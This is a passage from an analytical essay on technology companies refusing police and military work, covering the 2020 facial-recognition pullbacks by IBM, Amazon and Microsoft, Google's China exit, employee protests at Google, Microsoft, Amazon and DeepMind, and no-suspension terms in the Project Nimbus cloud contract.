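On 25 May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against racism in policing spread across the United States. On 8 June, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five Democratic members of Congress who were introducing a police reform bill that day. In the letter, reprinted in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, he announced that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He also opposed using any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national dialogue on whether the police should use facial recognition at all. IBM would keep supporting existing clients as needed, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020).

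In 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service. It made an exception for organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules.

In 2020, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told an online event that the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights". Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* that Microsoft had no such customers at the time.

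### Did Amazon and Microsoft copy IBM?

IBM's decision to leave the market owed less to the protests than its date suggests, though they may explain why the company announced it when it did. A representative told Axios that IBM had made the decision over a period of months, most of which must have been before Floyd's death, and had already informed customers. Researchers and campaigners had criticised the technology for more than two years, according to The Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020). Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ made more errors on women and people with darker skin.

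The case for imitation is strongest for Amazon, which had resisted the same critics for years. Andy Jassy, then head of its cloud business, had defended police sales in an interview with PBS Frontline, saying that Amazon would cut off customers if it had documented cases of them breaking the law or violating people's civil liberties. Amazon changed its position two days after IBM's letter, but this was also two days after the police reform bill was introduced, and its statement mentioned Congress but neither IBM nor the protests. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) notes that the company did not explain the timing. Its silence about IBM is weak evidence either way, since companies seldom credit competitors for influencing their policies.

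Smith said it was important to recognise what IBM and Amazon had done, and that it was similar to what Microsoft was already doing. Their announcements may well have prompted Microsoft to turn an existing practice into a public promise, but they did not stop any sales that Microsoft was making.

The three firms also refused different things. IBM dropped a product line for all customers, Amazon paused one use for a year, and Microsoft made its refusal depend on a future law. If the firms had copied each other closely, their terms would probably have been more similar, though each may have taken only the general idea from the others and chosen the version that required it to give up the least.

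An earlier refusal helps to separate the explanations. Axon, the country's largest seller of police body cameras, had come out against facial recognition in 2019, according to Government Technology's *Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against Facial Recognition*. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made no comparable announcements for about a year. They may have paid little attention to a body-camera company. The delay would also fit the explanation that the protests and the bill in Congress lowered firms' thresholds for refusing in 2020, so that an example that had little effect in 2019 could now spread.

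The protests and IBM's letter probably both influenced rivals. The protests made police sales embarrassing for every large technology company, and IBM's letter then made Amazon and Microsoft the obvious companies for journalists to call. Amazon might have paused its sales that summer without the letter, but the letter probably affected when it did so, and possibly whether it did so at all.

### How much the refusals cost

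All three firms stated a principle, and the police still wanted the technology, but it is doubtful that the refusals were costly. SiliconANGLE (2020), citing CNBC, reported that IBM's facial recognition business earned no significant revenue. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar expected little financial effect on a company worth $105 billion. The commentary printed with IBM's letter suggested that IBM would lose some business but win allies in government and avoid possible lawsuits and boycotts.

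Amazon's known police revenue was tiny. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, started using Rekognition in 2017, and MIT Media Lab's *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined* described it as Rekognition's only known police client. The office spent about $700 to upload its first large set of photographs and then paid about $7 a month, according to the Daily Herald. At that rate, a thousand similar customers would have brought Amazon $84,000 a year. Neither Amazon nor the police disclosed much, so there may have been other police customers. Amazon had pitched the service to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports migrants, so it may have expected a much larger market later.

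Microsoft gave up only future sales, and it had already turned down business of this kind. It had rejected a California police department's request for real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

In the threshold model, a firm with this little to lose has a low threshold, so the 2020 refusals are poor evidence about what rivals would do when refusing costs hundreds of millions of dollars. What a firm had to lose also helps to explain why companies that specialised in facial recognition did not join in. They saw the same protests and read the same letter from IBM, but many of them depended on government customers.

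### What the three firms did next

Amazon extended its one-year moratorium indefinitely in May 2021, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021), the state branch of a civil liberties group. The May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still bar police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons.

The same terms set separate rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use the feature in criminal investigations. These agencies must have a trained person review any match before acting on it, and must tell the public how they use the technology. The terms cite an FBI statement as an example of such a disclosure. Amazon apparently distinguishes between police departments, which it refuses to supply, and other investigators, whom it will supply on these conditions.

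Microsoft set a similar limit. Smith would not commit to a moratorium for federal law enforcement, saying only that no federal agency was then using the product, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won't commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*. In 2024 Microsoft also barred police anywhere in the world from using its Azure OpenAI service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras. In July 2025 it still prohibited the use of its Azure face recognition services "by or for" US police departments.

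IBM's promise held up less well. In August 2020, two months after the letter, it signed a £7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a platform that would let police search a national database for biometric matches, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. The matching algorithm was part of the existing database. In 2023 IBM went further, signing a £54.7 million contract for a biometrics system whose last stage was facial matching for law enforcement, according to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*.

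IBM denied breaking its word, saying that the system was not general-purpose facial recognition, could not process video and would not serve mass surveillance. But the system compares one face with a whole database. In September 2020 IBM had said this "one-to-many" matching was the kind most likely to lead to mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM never promised in its letter to Congress to stop working for the police, so it may have kept to its wording, but someone who read the letter in June 2020 would have been surprised by the contract.

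### What police could still buy

American police had other suppliers long before IBM's letter. The Daily Herald reported in 2019 that some agencies were searching state or FBI databases with systems built by Cognitec, IDEMIA and NEC. Clearview AI, a New York start-up, offered a more powerful tool that let customers search for a stranger's face among billions of photographs the company had copied from the internet. In May 2020 Clearview announced that it would stop selling to private companies, which left it more dependent on the police just before the larger firms withdrew.

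Clearview's police business continued. Nashville's airport police began using Clearview in May 2020 and were still using it in 2026 (Pipitone, *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*). Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that the company had run nearly a million searches for US police. In September 2026, Kimery reported that the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs planned to buy six accounts for missing-person cases without inviting other bids (*Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). In November, commissioners in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, put a Clearview contract on their agenda (Thomason, 2026, *Harris County to consider AI facial recognition contract and flood mitigation funding*).

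Some police may not need to buy facial recognition, because ICE wants to share its own tool with thousands of local officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

The refusals therefore created a lasting norm among the large general-purpose technology companies, or at least between Amazon and Microsoft, without raising the minimum standard across the market. On the day he announced Microsoft's position, Smith warned that the country would not necessarily be better off if all the responsible companies left the market to firms that were "not prepared to take a stance". This is the replacement argument again, though the three firms had sold so little to American police that Clearview had few of their customers to take over.

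The refusals may nevertheless have slowed the technology's spread. Rekognition cost very little and needed no special equipment, so a small sheriff's office could start using it almost at once. If Amazon had kept selling it and Microsoft had competed on price, many more departments might now have facial recognition. Nobody can measure how many sales, if any, the refusals prevented, but slower spread is a more realistic benefit than an end to police facial recognition.

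### Laws that bound every supplier

Amazon and Microsoft had both asked for a federal law on facial recognition. A firm that has refused a sale has a commercial reason to want such a law, because it also binds the competitors that would otherwise make the sale. Campaigners sometimes objected to the laws these firms wanted. The American Civil Liberties Union accused Microsoft of promoting state bills that would legitimise police use of the technology.

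The Hill's *Microsoft will not sell facial recognition tech to police without federal law* noted that several federal bills were before Congress in June 2020. None of them became law, but some cities and states passed their own restrictions. Boston banned its police from using facial recognition that same month, and Portland, Oregon, followed in September. A city's ban applies even if a supplier is willing to sell, so it restricts the police there in a way that the companies' refusals could not. Some governments later loosened their restrictions. Virginia largely barred local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and then allowed it under conditions in 2022, and New Orleans relaxed a ban it had passed in 2020.

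Legal action has constrained Clearview more directly than its larger competitors' example did. In 2022, the company settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that in October 2026 the company was still contesting a fine from Britain's data protection regulator and an order to delete data, which it said could end its business.

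### Google leaves censored search in China

Ten years before IBM's letter, Google made a much more expensive refusal, and none of its main competitors followed. Google had opened a Chinese search site in 2006 and removed results that China's government prohibited. On 12 January 2010, its chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced that hackers in China had attacked Google and at least twenty other large companies, and that one of their aims was to read the email of human rights activists. He said Google would no longer censor its results, even if that meant closing the site. In March, the company began sending mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, although China's internet filters still blocked many of the results.

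Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from about 36% at the end of 2009 to about 20% a year later, according to the research firm Analysys International. The share of Baidu, the market leader, rose from 58% to about 76%. Analysts put Google's annual revenue in China at a few hundred million dollars, a small part of the nearly $24 billion it earned worldwide in 2009. But China already had more internet users than any other country, so most of the revenue Google lost was future revenue. The refusal was plainly costly, even though the attack gave Google a security reason as well as a moral one to reconsider its presence in China.

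Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said his company would stay in China and obey its laws. Its search engine, Bing, continued to filter results there, and in 2011 Microsoft agreed to supply Baidu with results for English-language searches. Yahoo publicly sided with Google, but it had handed its Chinese operations to Alibaba in 2005. Alibaba called Yahoo's statement "reckless" and continued as before.

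Several things kept Google's refusal from spreading. Its departure made staying in China more profitable for both Baidu and Microsoft. Baidu was a Chinese company with most of its business at home, so it could not leave China or openly defy the censors. Microsoft had a small share of Chinese search and could hope to gain some of Google's. It also sold Windows and Office in China, and the government could have made those sales harder. American police departments had no comparable power over Amazon in 2020.

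The 2010 case even had a common cause, since the same hackers had attacked many companies. But most of the victims never identified themselves, and few of their customers were demanding that they leave China. An event that affects a whole industry does little to lower firms' thresholds if they can keep quiet about it.

Google later softened its position. By 2018 it was developing a censored search engine for China, the project Peter Thiel attacked, but it abandoned the work after employees and members of Congress objected.

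## Employee protest as the source of a refusal

Google's employees helped end both its Maven contract and its censored search engine for China. Few technology workers have a formal say in what their employer sells, so they mostly influence these decisions by making it harder for management to go ahead with a sale. To change what a whole industry accepts, they usually also have to make it harder for rival companies to take the same work.

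### How staff impose a cost

Resignation is the most direct form of employee protest. A company that loses an engineer has to find a replacement and wait for that person to learn the job, and a competitor may hire the engineer who left. News of a resignation can also deter potential recruits, though this is hard to measure because there is no record of people who never apply.

Staff who stay can slow the work down. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, stopped working the day after Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She combined sick leave with holiday to do so, and resigned in October. One absent engineer makes little difference to Google, but the campaign against its military contracts also includes plans for "research strikes",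 in which staff would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

Employees can also tell outsiders what the company is doing. Most of Google's staff learned about Maven only shortly before the public did. The Guardian used leaked Microsoft documents for its August 2025 report on phone calls that Israel's military had stored on Microsoft's cloud. Leaks alert customers, investors and legislators, who may have more influence over management than staff do.

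Management has to weigh these costs against the value of the contract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contract would bring in $50 million of profit and each researcher who resigns over it costs $3 million to replace. Refusing the contract would then be worthwhile if accepting it caused at least 17 resignations, not counting researchers who would have left anyway.

Management can see from a petition how many employees object, but not how many would resign. In the protest over Project Maven, roughly one Google employee resigned for every 330 who signed the petition. At that rate, about two of 600 signers would resign. Management may still worry about the rest, who could leak documents, work less hard or leave later.

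Resigning can also weaken a protest. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, so the remaining critics lose their most determined allies. The dozen employees who left Google over Maven could no longer organise inside the company against its next military contract.

### When the threat is credible

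Staff have more leverage if their skills are scarce. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its managers worry a lot about losing researchers. Her sources were supporters of a union at DeepMind, who have an interest in sounding strong, but competition for leading AI researchers is certainly intense. An engineer who maintains an ordinary business application is easier to replace.

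Objectors also need a way to find each other. Amazon employees circulated their demands on an email list called We Won't Build It. Without something similar, a worker may not know how many colleagues agree, and may reasonably be afraid to speak first. Granovetter's threshold problem thus applies to individual employees as well as to firms.

Employees' threat to stop work is strongest when the disputed product depends on their continued work. For Maven, Google's engineers had to develop software for drone footage. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), the April 2026 deal gave the Pentagon access to Google's models through an API, which lets a customer's own software use them. Google's researchers had already built those models for general use, so no single team could stop the deal by refusing to work.

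A strike across Gemini would be far more powerful than a boycott of one project, because it would affect every customer. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that the companies could not withstand strikes. But the existing models would keep answering requests during a strike, so it would probably hurt Google more by delaying its next model than by interrupting the Pentagon's use of the current one. It would also require many people to risk their jobs over a use of Gemini that accounts for only a small part of Google's business.

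### Five protests compared

| Company and date | Demand | Participants | Management's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2018–19 | End police sales of Rekognition; stop hosting Palantir | About 450 to 500 signatories | The government should make the rules | Police sales continued until June 2020; Palantir still uses Amazon's cloud |
| Microsoft, 2019 | Cancel the HoloLens army contract; develop no weapons | More than 200 signatories | Democratic institutions should have the technology | The contract went ahead |
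| Google, 2024 | Drop Project Nimbus | Sit-ins at two offices | About 50 dismissals | The contract continued |
| Microsoft, 2025 | End work for Israel's military | Interrupted events, an encampment and a sit-in | Dismissals; a review after press reports | Microsoft cut off some services to one unit |
| Google, April 2026 | Refuse classified military work | About 600 signatories, later about 1,000 | A memo defending military work | Google signed the deal |

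In June 2018, Amazon employees began circulating a letter that objected to sales of Rekognition to police and called on Amazon to remove Palantir from its cloud, as Gray (2018) reported in *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*. The letter had 450 signatures by October, according to Carbone (2018) in *450 Amazon employees protest facial recognition software being sold to police*. Staff recirculated it the next summer, and Amazon answered that the government should make the rules, according to BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Said The Government Should Decide Whether It Can Sell Tech To The Government*. Amazon paused sales to police in June 2020. The employees may have made that decision easier by preparing the arguments for it, but they had not been able to bring it about alone.

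Microsoft's staff protested against a much larger contract than Maven. In November 2018 the US Army had awarded the company $479 million to turn its HoloLens headset, which overlays computer images on the wearer's view, into equipment that would give soldiers "increased lethality". Axios' *Microsoft workers again upset about US military work* (2019) reprinted the letter in which the signatories asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, publicly ban weapons work, and set up an outside ethics board with the power to enforce the ban. The signatories pointed out that many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the contract, thinking it would help architects and surgeons.

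More than 50 people backed the letter at first, and more than 200 did later, according to Silicon Republic. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the decision was not about what 100 people wanted but about being "a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy" (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft Responds to HoloLens Military Training Concerns*, 2019). In 2021 the Army awarded Microsoft a production contract worth up to $21.9 billion. Microsoft handed the programme to the defence company Anduril in 2025 after years of technical problems, including headsets that made soldiers feel sick.

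Google responded more harshly in April 2024, when employees occupied offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, over Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, by the organisers' count. It said they had disrupted colleagues' work, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders. Pichai told staff in a memo that Google "is a business" and not a place to debate politics. Google presented the dismissals as punishment for disruption, not for holding an opinion, but they still showed other employees that they could lose their jobs for this kind of protest.

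Protesters lost their jobs at Microsoft too, but the company partly gave way. In April 2025 it ended the employment of two people who had interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebrations, and in May it dismissed another who had interrupted a speech by Nadella. After The Guardian's report in August, protesters camped at the company's headquarters and occupied Brad Smith's office, and Microsoft dismissed several more. In September it cut off the Israeli military unit's access to some services, and Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting when he announced the decision. The insiders who supplied the documents may therefore have achieved more than the protesters who occupied his office, though the protests kept the story in the news.

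More than 20 Google directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the April 2026 letter, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports their argument that Google could not monitor how the Pentagon used its AI on classified networks, which are cut off from the internet, so it would have to trust the Pentagon not to use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The letter became public on Monday 27 April, and Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg.

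The letter therefore arrived very late, though some staff had been lobbying for much longer. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, said he had tried for two months to prevent the agreement. The letter's signatures later grew to about a thousand, but a colleague of Turner's said that many employees did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it internally. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports both accounts.

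None of these protests stopped a contract by itself. Amazon and Microsoft changed course only when the press, legislators or the wider public were also pressing them, and Microsoft's change was much smaller than its protesters had demanded. The table omits any quiet objections that persuaded a manager not to bid, so it probably understates what staff can achieve.

### Why leverage fell after 2018

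The protest of April 2026 had far fewer signatories than the one over Maven. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, so the 4,000 people who signed the Maven petition were nearly 5% of the workforce. By 2025 Alphabet had nearly 200,000 employees. Six hundred signatories were 0.3% of that number, and a thousand were 0.5%.

Job insecurity is one explanation. Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, said in Beatrice Nolan's article that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers and made it harder for them to organise. Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, its largest round. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Google's staff can evidently still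 gather thousands of signatures, but more of them signed to protect their jobs than to oppose the Pentagon deal. The comparison is imperfect because the organisers of the April letter had little time and addressed AI researchers in particular.

Google also learned from Maven to restrict communication among employees, according to Laura Nolan, who said it shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network. She left in 2018, so she presumably heard some of this from former colleagues. But her account fits the complaint that many staff in 2026 had not heard of the deal or the letter.

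By 2026 Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already accepted similar terms. Google could have argued in 2018 too that a rival would take the work if it refused, but now rivals had agreed to the clause that Google's staff opposed, which made it harder to describe the clause as extreme.

Refusing had also become riskier. The Pentagon did not punish Google for leaving Maven, but in 2026 the government had just ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labeled the company a supply chain risk. A protest strong enough to make Google give up Maven might be much too weak to make it risk similar penalties.

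These explanations are difficult to tell apart because each would contribute to the decline. Some of the decline may also have nothing to do with leverage. Employees who strongly opposed military work have had eight years to leave Google, and others may have changed their minds, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Does protest cross company lines?

When one firm refuses work, employees at its rivals can ask for the same refusal. In October 2018, after Google withdrew from the JEDI competition, Microsoft employees published an open letter asking their company not to bid, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft bid anyway and later won the contract. Fortune (2020) reported that in June 2020, within two weeks of the announcements by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft about facial recognition, more than 1,600 Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop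 selling technology to the police. Google replied that police departments could go on using general products such as Gmail. In both cases, employees at a rival firm called for a similar refusal, but the firm did not make one.

The clearest test came in February 2026, when Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Anthropic's competitors. In a joint letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI urged both companies to "stand together" and refuse the same uses. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

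This reading makes sense if Google and OpenAI were like the firms in the threshold model that would refuse if one other firm did, but would not go first. Reliable information about the other company could then change what each decides. But the letter provided information about employees, whereas each company needed to know what the other's management would do.

By the evening of Thursday 26 February, more than 160 Google employees and more than 40 OpenAI employees had signed the letter, some anonymously. They were a small share of staff at both companies, including OpenAI, which had fewer than 10,000 employees, as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) noted. That night, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that he was negotiating with the Pentagon. He announced a deal late on Friday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault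 on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley*. The letter eventually grew to nearly a thousand signatures, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*, but OpenAI, one of the two companies it addressed, had already signed its deal with the Pentagon.

More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for Anthropic's red lines to apply to Gemini, according to The Decoder. No Tech For Apartheid, the campaign behind the 2024 sit-ins, called on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to reject the Pentagon's terms. In March, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would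 damage the American AI industry. An employee can believe that and still be happy for Google to accept the Pentagon's terms, so the brief is weaker evidence of support for the red lines than the letter.

The protests probably made the deal more damaging for OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Staff, customers and the press were complaining at the same time, so nobody can say how much of this was due to the employees. They may have helped improve the wording of OpenAI's contract, but they did not get OpenAI to refuse the deal.

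Google's deal two months later attracted less attention, although legal experts considered its terms weaker. A DeepMind researcher suggested in Beatrice Nolan's article that the company was hoping people had moved on and would treat such contracts as normal. If so, the threshold model also works in reverse, with the first rival to accept a disputed clause taking most of the criticism and each later one finding it easier to follow. Staff at later companies would then have to protest harder than those at the first to put the same pressure on their employers. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the order of events is consistent with this one.

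### The union drive at DeepMind

In May 2026, DeepMind's British staff sought a more lasting form of pressure than a letter by asking Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They want Google to end its work for the US and Israeli militaries, restore the weapons pledge it dropped in 2025, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Nolan reports that the CWU said 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted for the bid, but that there had been no vote among staff in general.

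Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediation body, as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported. The talks went badly. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, for a ballot covering about 1,000 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Staff expect the vote in the coming months.

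Winning recognition would not give DeepMind employees a veto over contracts. When the committee imposes recognition, British law requires an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and DeepMind's management says military contracts fall outside those subjects. A strike purely over who Google sells to might also lack legal protection, since the law protects strikes about workers' own employment. The demand for an individual right to refuse projects is more promising, because it concerns what an employee has to do at work. If enough researchers used that right, management could struggle to staff a project it had approved.

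Publicity has already led DeepMind to reconsider one of its contract terms. When Liguori resigned, she revealed that the company's employment contracts forbade researchers to disparage it for the rest of their lives. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now looking to amend them. Loosening the ban would make it less risky for researchers to resign in protest, which would make their threats to resign more believable.

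The organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy them. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that workers in the United States worry more about AI endangering humanity than about military contracts, and might organise over that instead. Only 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs there belong to a union.

### What AI workers think of defence work

People who sign protest letters are not a representative sample of AI professionals. In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States, and about three quarters felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Many were attracted by interesting problems and resources they could not get elsewhere. Their most common worry was how the Pentagon would use their work. Respondents were more comfortable with humanitarian projects than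 with battlefield ones.

In a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, Baobao Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between uses. Most respondents strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. The Georgetown sample was small, and both surveys predate ChatGPT, the war in Ukraine and the current military AI contracts, so they are a poor guide to how many people at Google or OpenAI would object today.

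They do fit the way the protesters' demands have changed. The Maven petition opposed all warfare technology, while the joint letter of February 2026 asked only for limits on two uses. When Kalinowski resigned, she said that AI had an important role in national security. A narrower demand should attract more people, including some who are proud to work on defence. Those who support their employer's contracts have little reason to write open letters, and the most enthusiastic can take jobs at Palantir or Anduril.

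### Should staff set defence policy?

Brad Smith argued against refusing military work in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018), published while Microsoft was bidding for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract. He argued that elected officials, Congress and the courts control the American military, and that a company can try to influence them like any other citizen. In his view, people who understand the technology lose their say in how the military uses it if they withdraw. He added that employees who object can move to another team.

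Offering a transfer helps someone assigned to a weapons project, but not the HoloLens engineers who found out afterwards what the Army wanted from their work. It helps someone working on Gemini even less, because every improvement to the model may also improve the military's version. Smith also acknowledged that some employees are citizens of other countries. Liguori, an Italian living in London, could not vote for the government whose military would use her work.

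The argument from democracy is more persuasive, but it depends on what the staff are trying to do. Employees who refuse to build a weapon leave the government free to buy it from somebody else, as the Pentagon did after Maven. They are no more overriding an election than a lawyer who declines to work for the state. Employees who try to get every capable supplier to refuse would, if they succeeded, be deciding what the military can have. Smith's objection would become stronger the more they raised the industry floor. It would also apply to executives who set red lines for the whole industry, since they are also unelected.

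## Cloud contracts written to prevent refusal

Employees who object to a contract often learn of it only after their company has signed. By then the buyer may have made it hard for the company to leave. A buyer's countermeasure is a contract term, or a way of organising a purchase, that makes a supplier's later refusal impossible, ruinously expensive for the supplier, or harmless to the buyer.

The best-documented example is Project Nimbus, a roughly $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Microsoft competed for Nimbus and lost. It sold cloud services to Israel's military under its standard commercial terms, and in September 2025 it relied on those terms to cut off part of an intelligence unit's access.

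### How countermeasures work

A government is in its strongest position before it chooses a supplier, because several companies want the contract. Its position weakens once its ministries have moved their records and software to one company's cloud, since leaving could take months or years. The supplier could then win concessions just by threatening to suspend the service. Countermeasures let the government use its early advantage to protect itself later. The main kinds are:

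- The supplier has no right to suspend the service, even if the buyer breaks the supplier's usage policy. If it stops anyway, it faces a lawsuit and penalties.
- The supplier may not exclude particular agencies or uses. It has to serve the whole government or break the whole contract.
- The supplier keeps the data in the buyer's country, where the buyer's courts can enforce the contract and foreign courts have less reach.
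- The buyer hires more than one supplier, so it can move work to another if one leaves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier discovers an army using its cloud for something its policy forbids. Continuing the service would cost the supplier $100 million in lost staff, customers and reputation, while suspending it would cost $60 million in profit. The supplier would suspend, and if the army expects this, it may agree to stop the forbidden use. If the contract also imposed an $80 million penalty for suspending, suspension would cost $140 million. The supplier would then continue the service, and the army would have no reason to negotiate and would never need to collect the penalty.

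A ban on excluding agencies matters most when the objectionable work is a small part of the contract. If one unit accounts for $5 million of a $60 million contract, a supplier that can drop that unit alone will do so once objections cost it more than $5 million. A supplier that must serve every unit or none will wait until objections cost it more than $60 million, even if there is no penalty for leaving.

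A buyer that hires several suppliers can instead leave each of them free to withdraw. In the JEDI competition, Google wanted the Pentagon to use several vendors, apparently so that it could leave objectionable work to the others. This arrangement makes it easier for a company to refuse work, but it also makes the refusal matter less to the buyer, because another supplier can take over.

### What Google and Amazon agreed to

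Israel's finance ministry designed Nimbus to serve the whole public sector, including the military. Orbach reported in March 2021 that the government expected to choose two winners, one for the main part of the work and one for a smaller part (*Israel’s Project Nimbus*). Amazon and Google won the next month, beating Microsoft, Oracle and IBM (Israel Hayom, *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector*, 2021).

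Some of the terms became public at once, in May 2021, when a finance ministry lawyer, Zviel Ganz, told reporters that the companies could neither shut down the service nor deny it to particular government bodies, as Data Center Dynamics reported. The government also published a 63-page overview of the contract, which The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) compared with Google's public statements.

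The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) described two leaked internal Google reports, one from before the company won the contract and one from after. In October 2025, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, the Hebrew outlet Local Call and The Guardian reported on leaked finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract.

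| Nimbus term | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| The suppliers may not stop the service or exclude agencies | On-the-record statement by a ministry lawyer |
| "Adjusted" terms of service replace the suppliers' standard ones | The government's published overview |
| Israel may use any service in the suppliers' catalogues | The government's published overview |
| The suppliers may not restrict Israel's access even if it breaks their standard terms, and face heavy penalties if they do | Leaked ministry documents |
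| Israel may change the contract unilaterally | A Google lawyer's email from before the bid |
| Israel may extend the contract to as long as 23 years | Google's second internal report |

According to The Wire, the ministry's analysis lists only a few limits on Israel, which may not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the companies' technology. The companies may not restrict Israel's access even if they change their policies later. If Google and Amazon both banned mass surveillance for every other customer, typical terms would tighten in the rest of the market, but Israel's terms would stay as they were in 2021, possibly for decades.

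The leaked contract also covers foreign court orders. American authorities can demand data that US companies store in Israel, because the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, covers data held abroad. Courts often forbid the company to tell its customer. The documents therefore require Google and Amazon to signal such an order with a payment whose amount matches the country's telephone code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Israeli officials noted that their demands might conflict with American law. Google and Amazon deny evading their legal obligations, but neither answered when The Guardian and its partners asked whether it had ever used the signal.

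Google understood much of this before it bid. In December 2020 a company lawyer, Edward du Boulay, warned executives that winning would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". The first internal report predicted that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software, and that this use could be linked to human rights violations in the West Bank. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to assess the deal, recommended withholding machine learning from the Israeli military. Google probably could not have followed this advice under a contract that lets the government use any service in the catalogue.

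According to the same report, Google went ahead because it estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and to companies such as the drug maker Teva. Refusing at the bidding stage would have put this wider business at risk, as well as Google's share of the $1.2 billion.

### What the companies say

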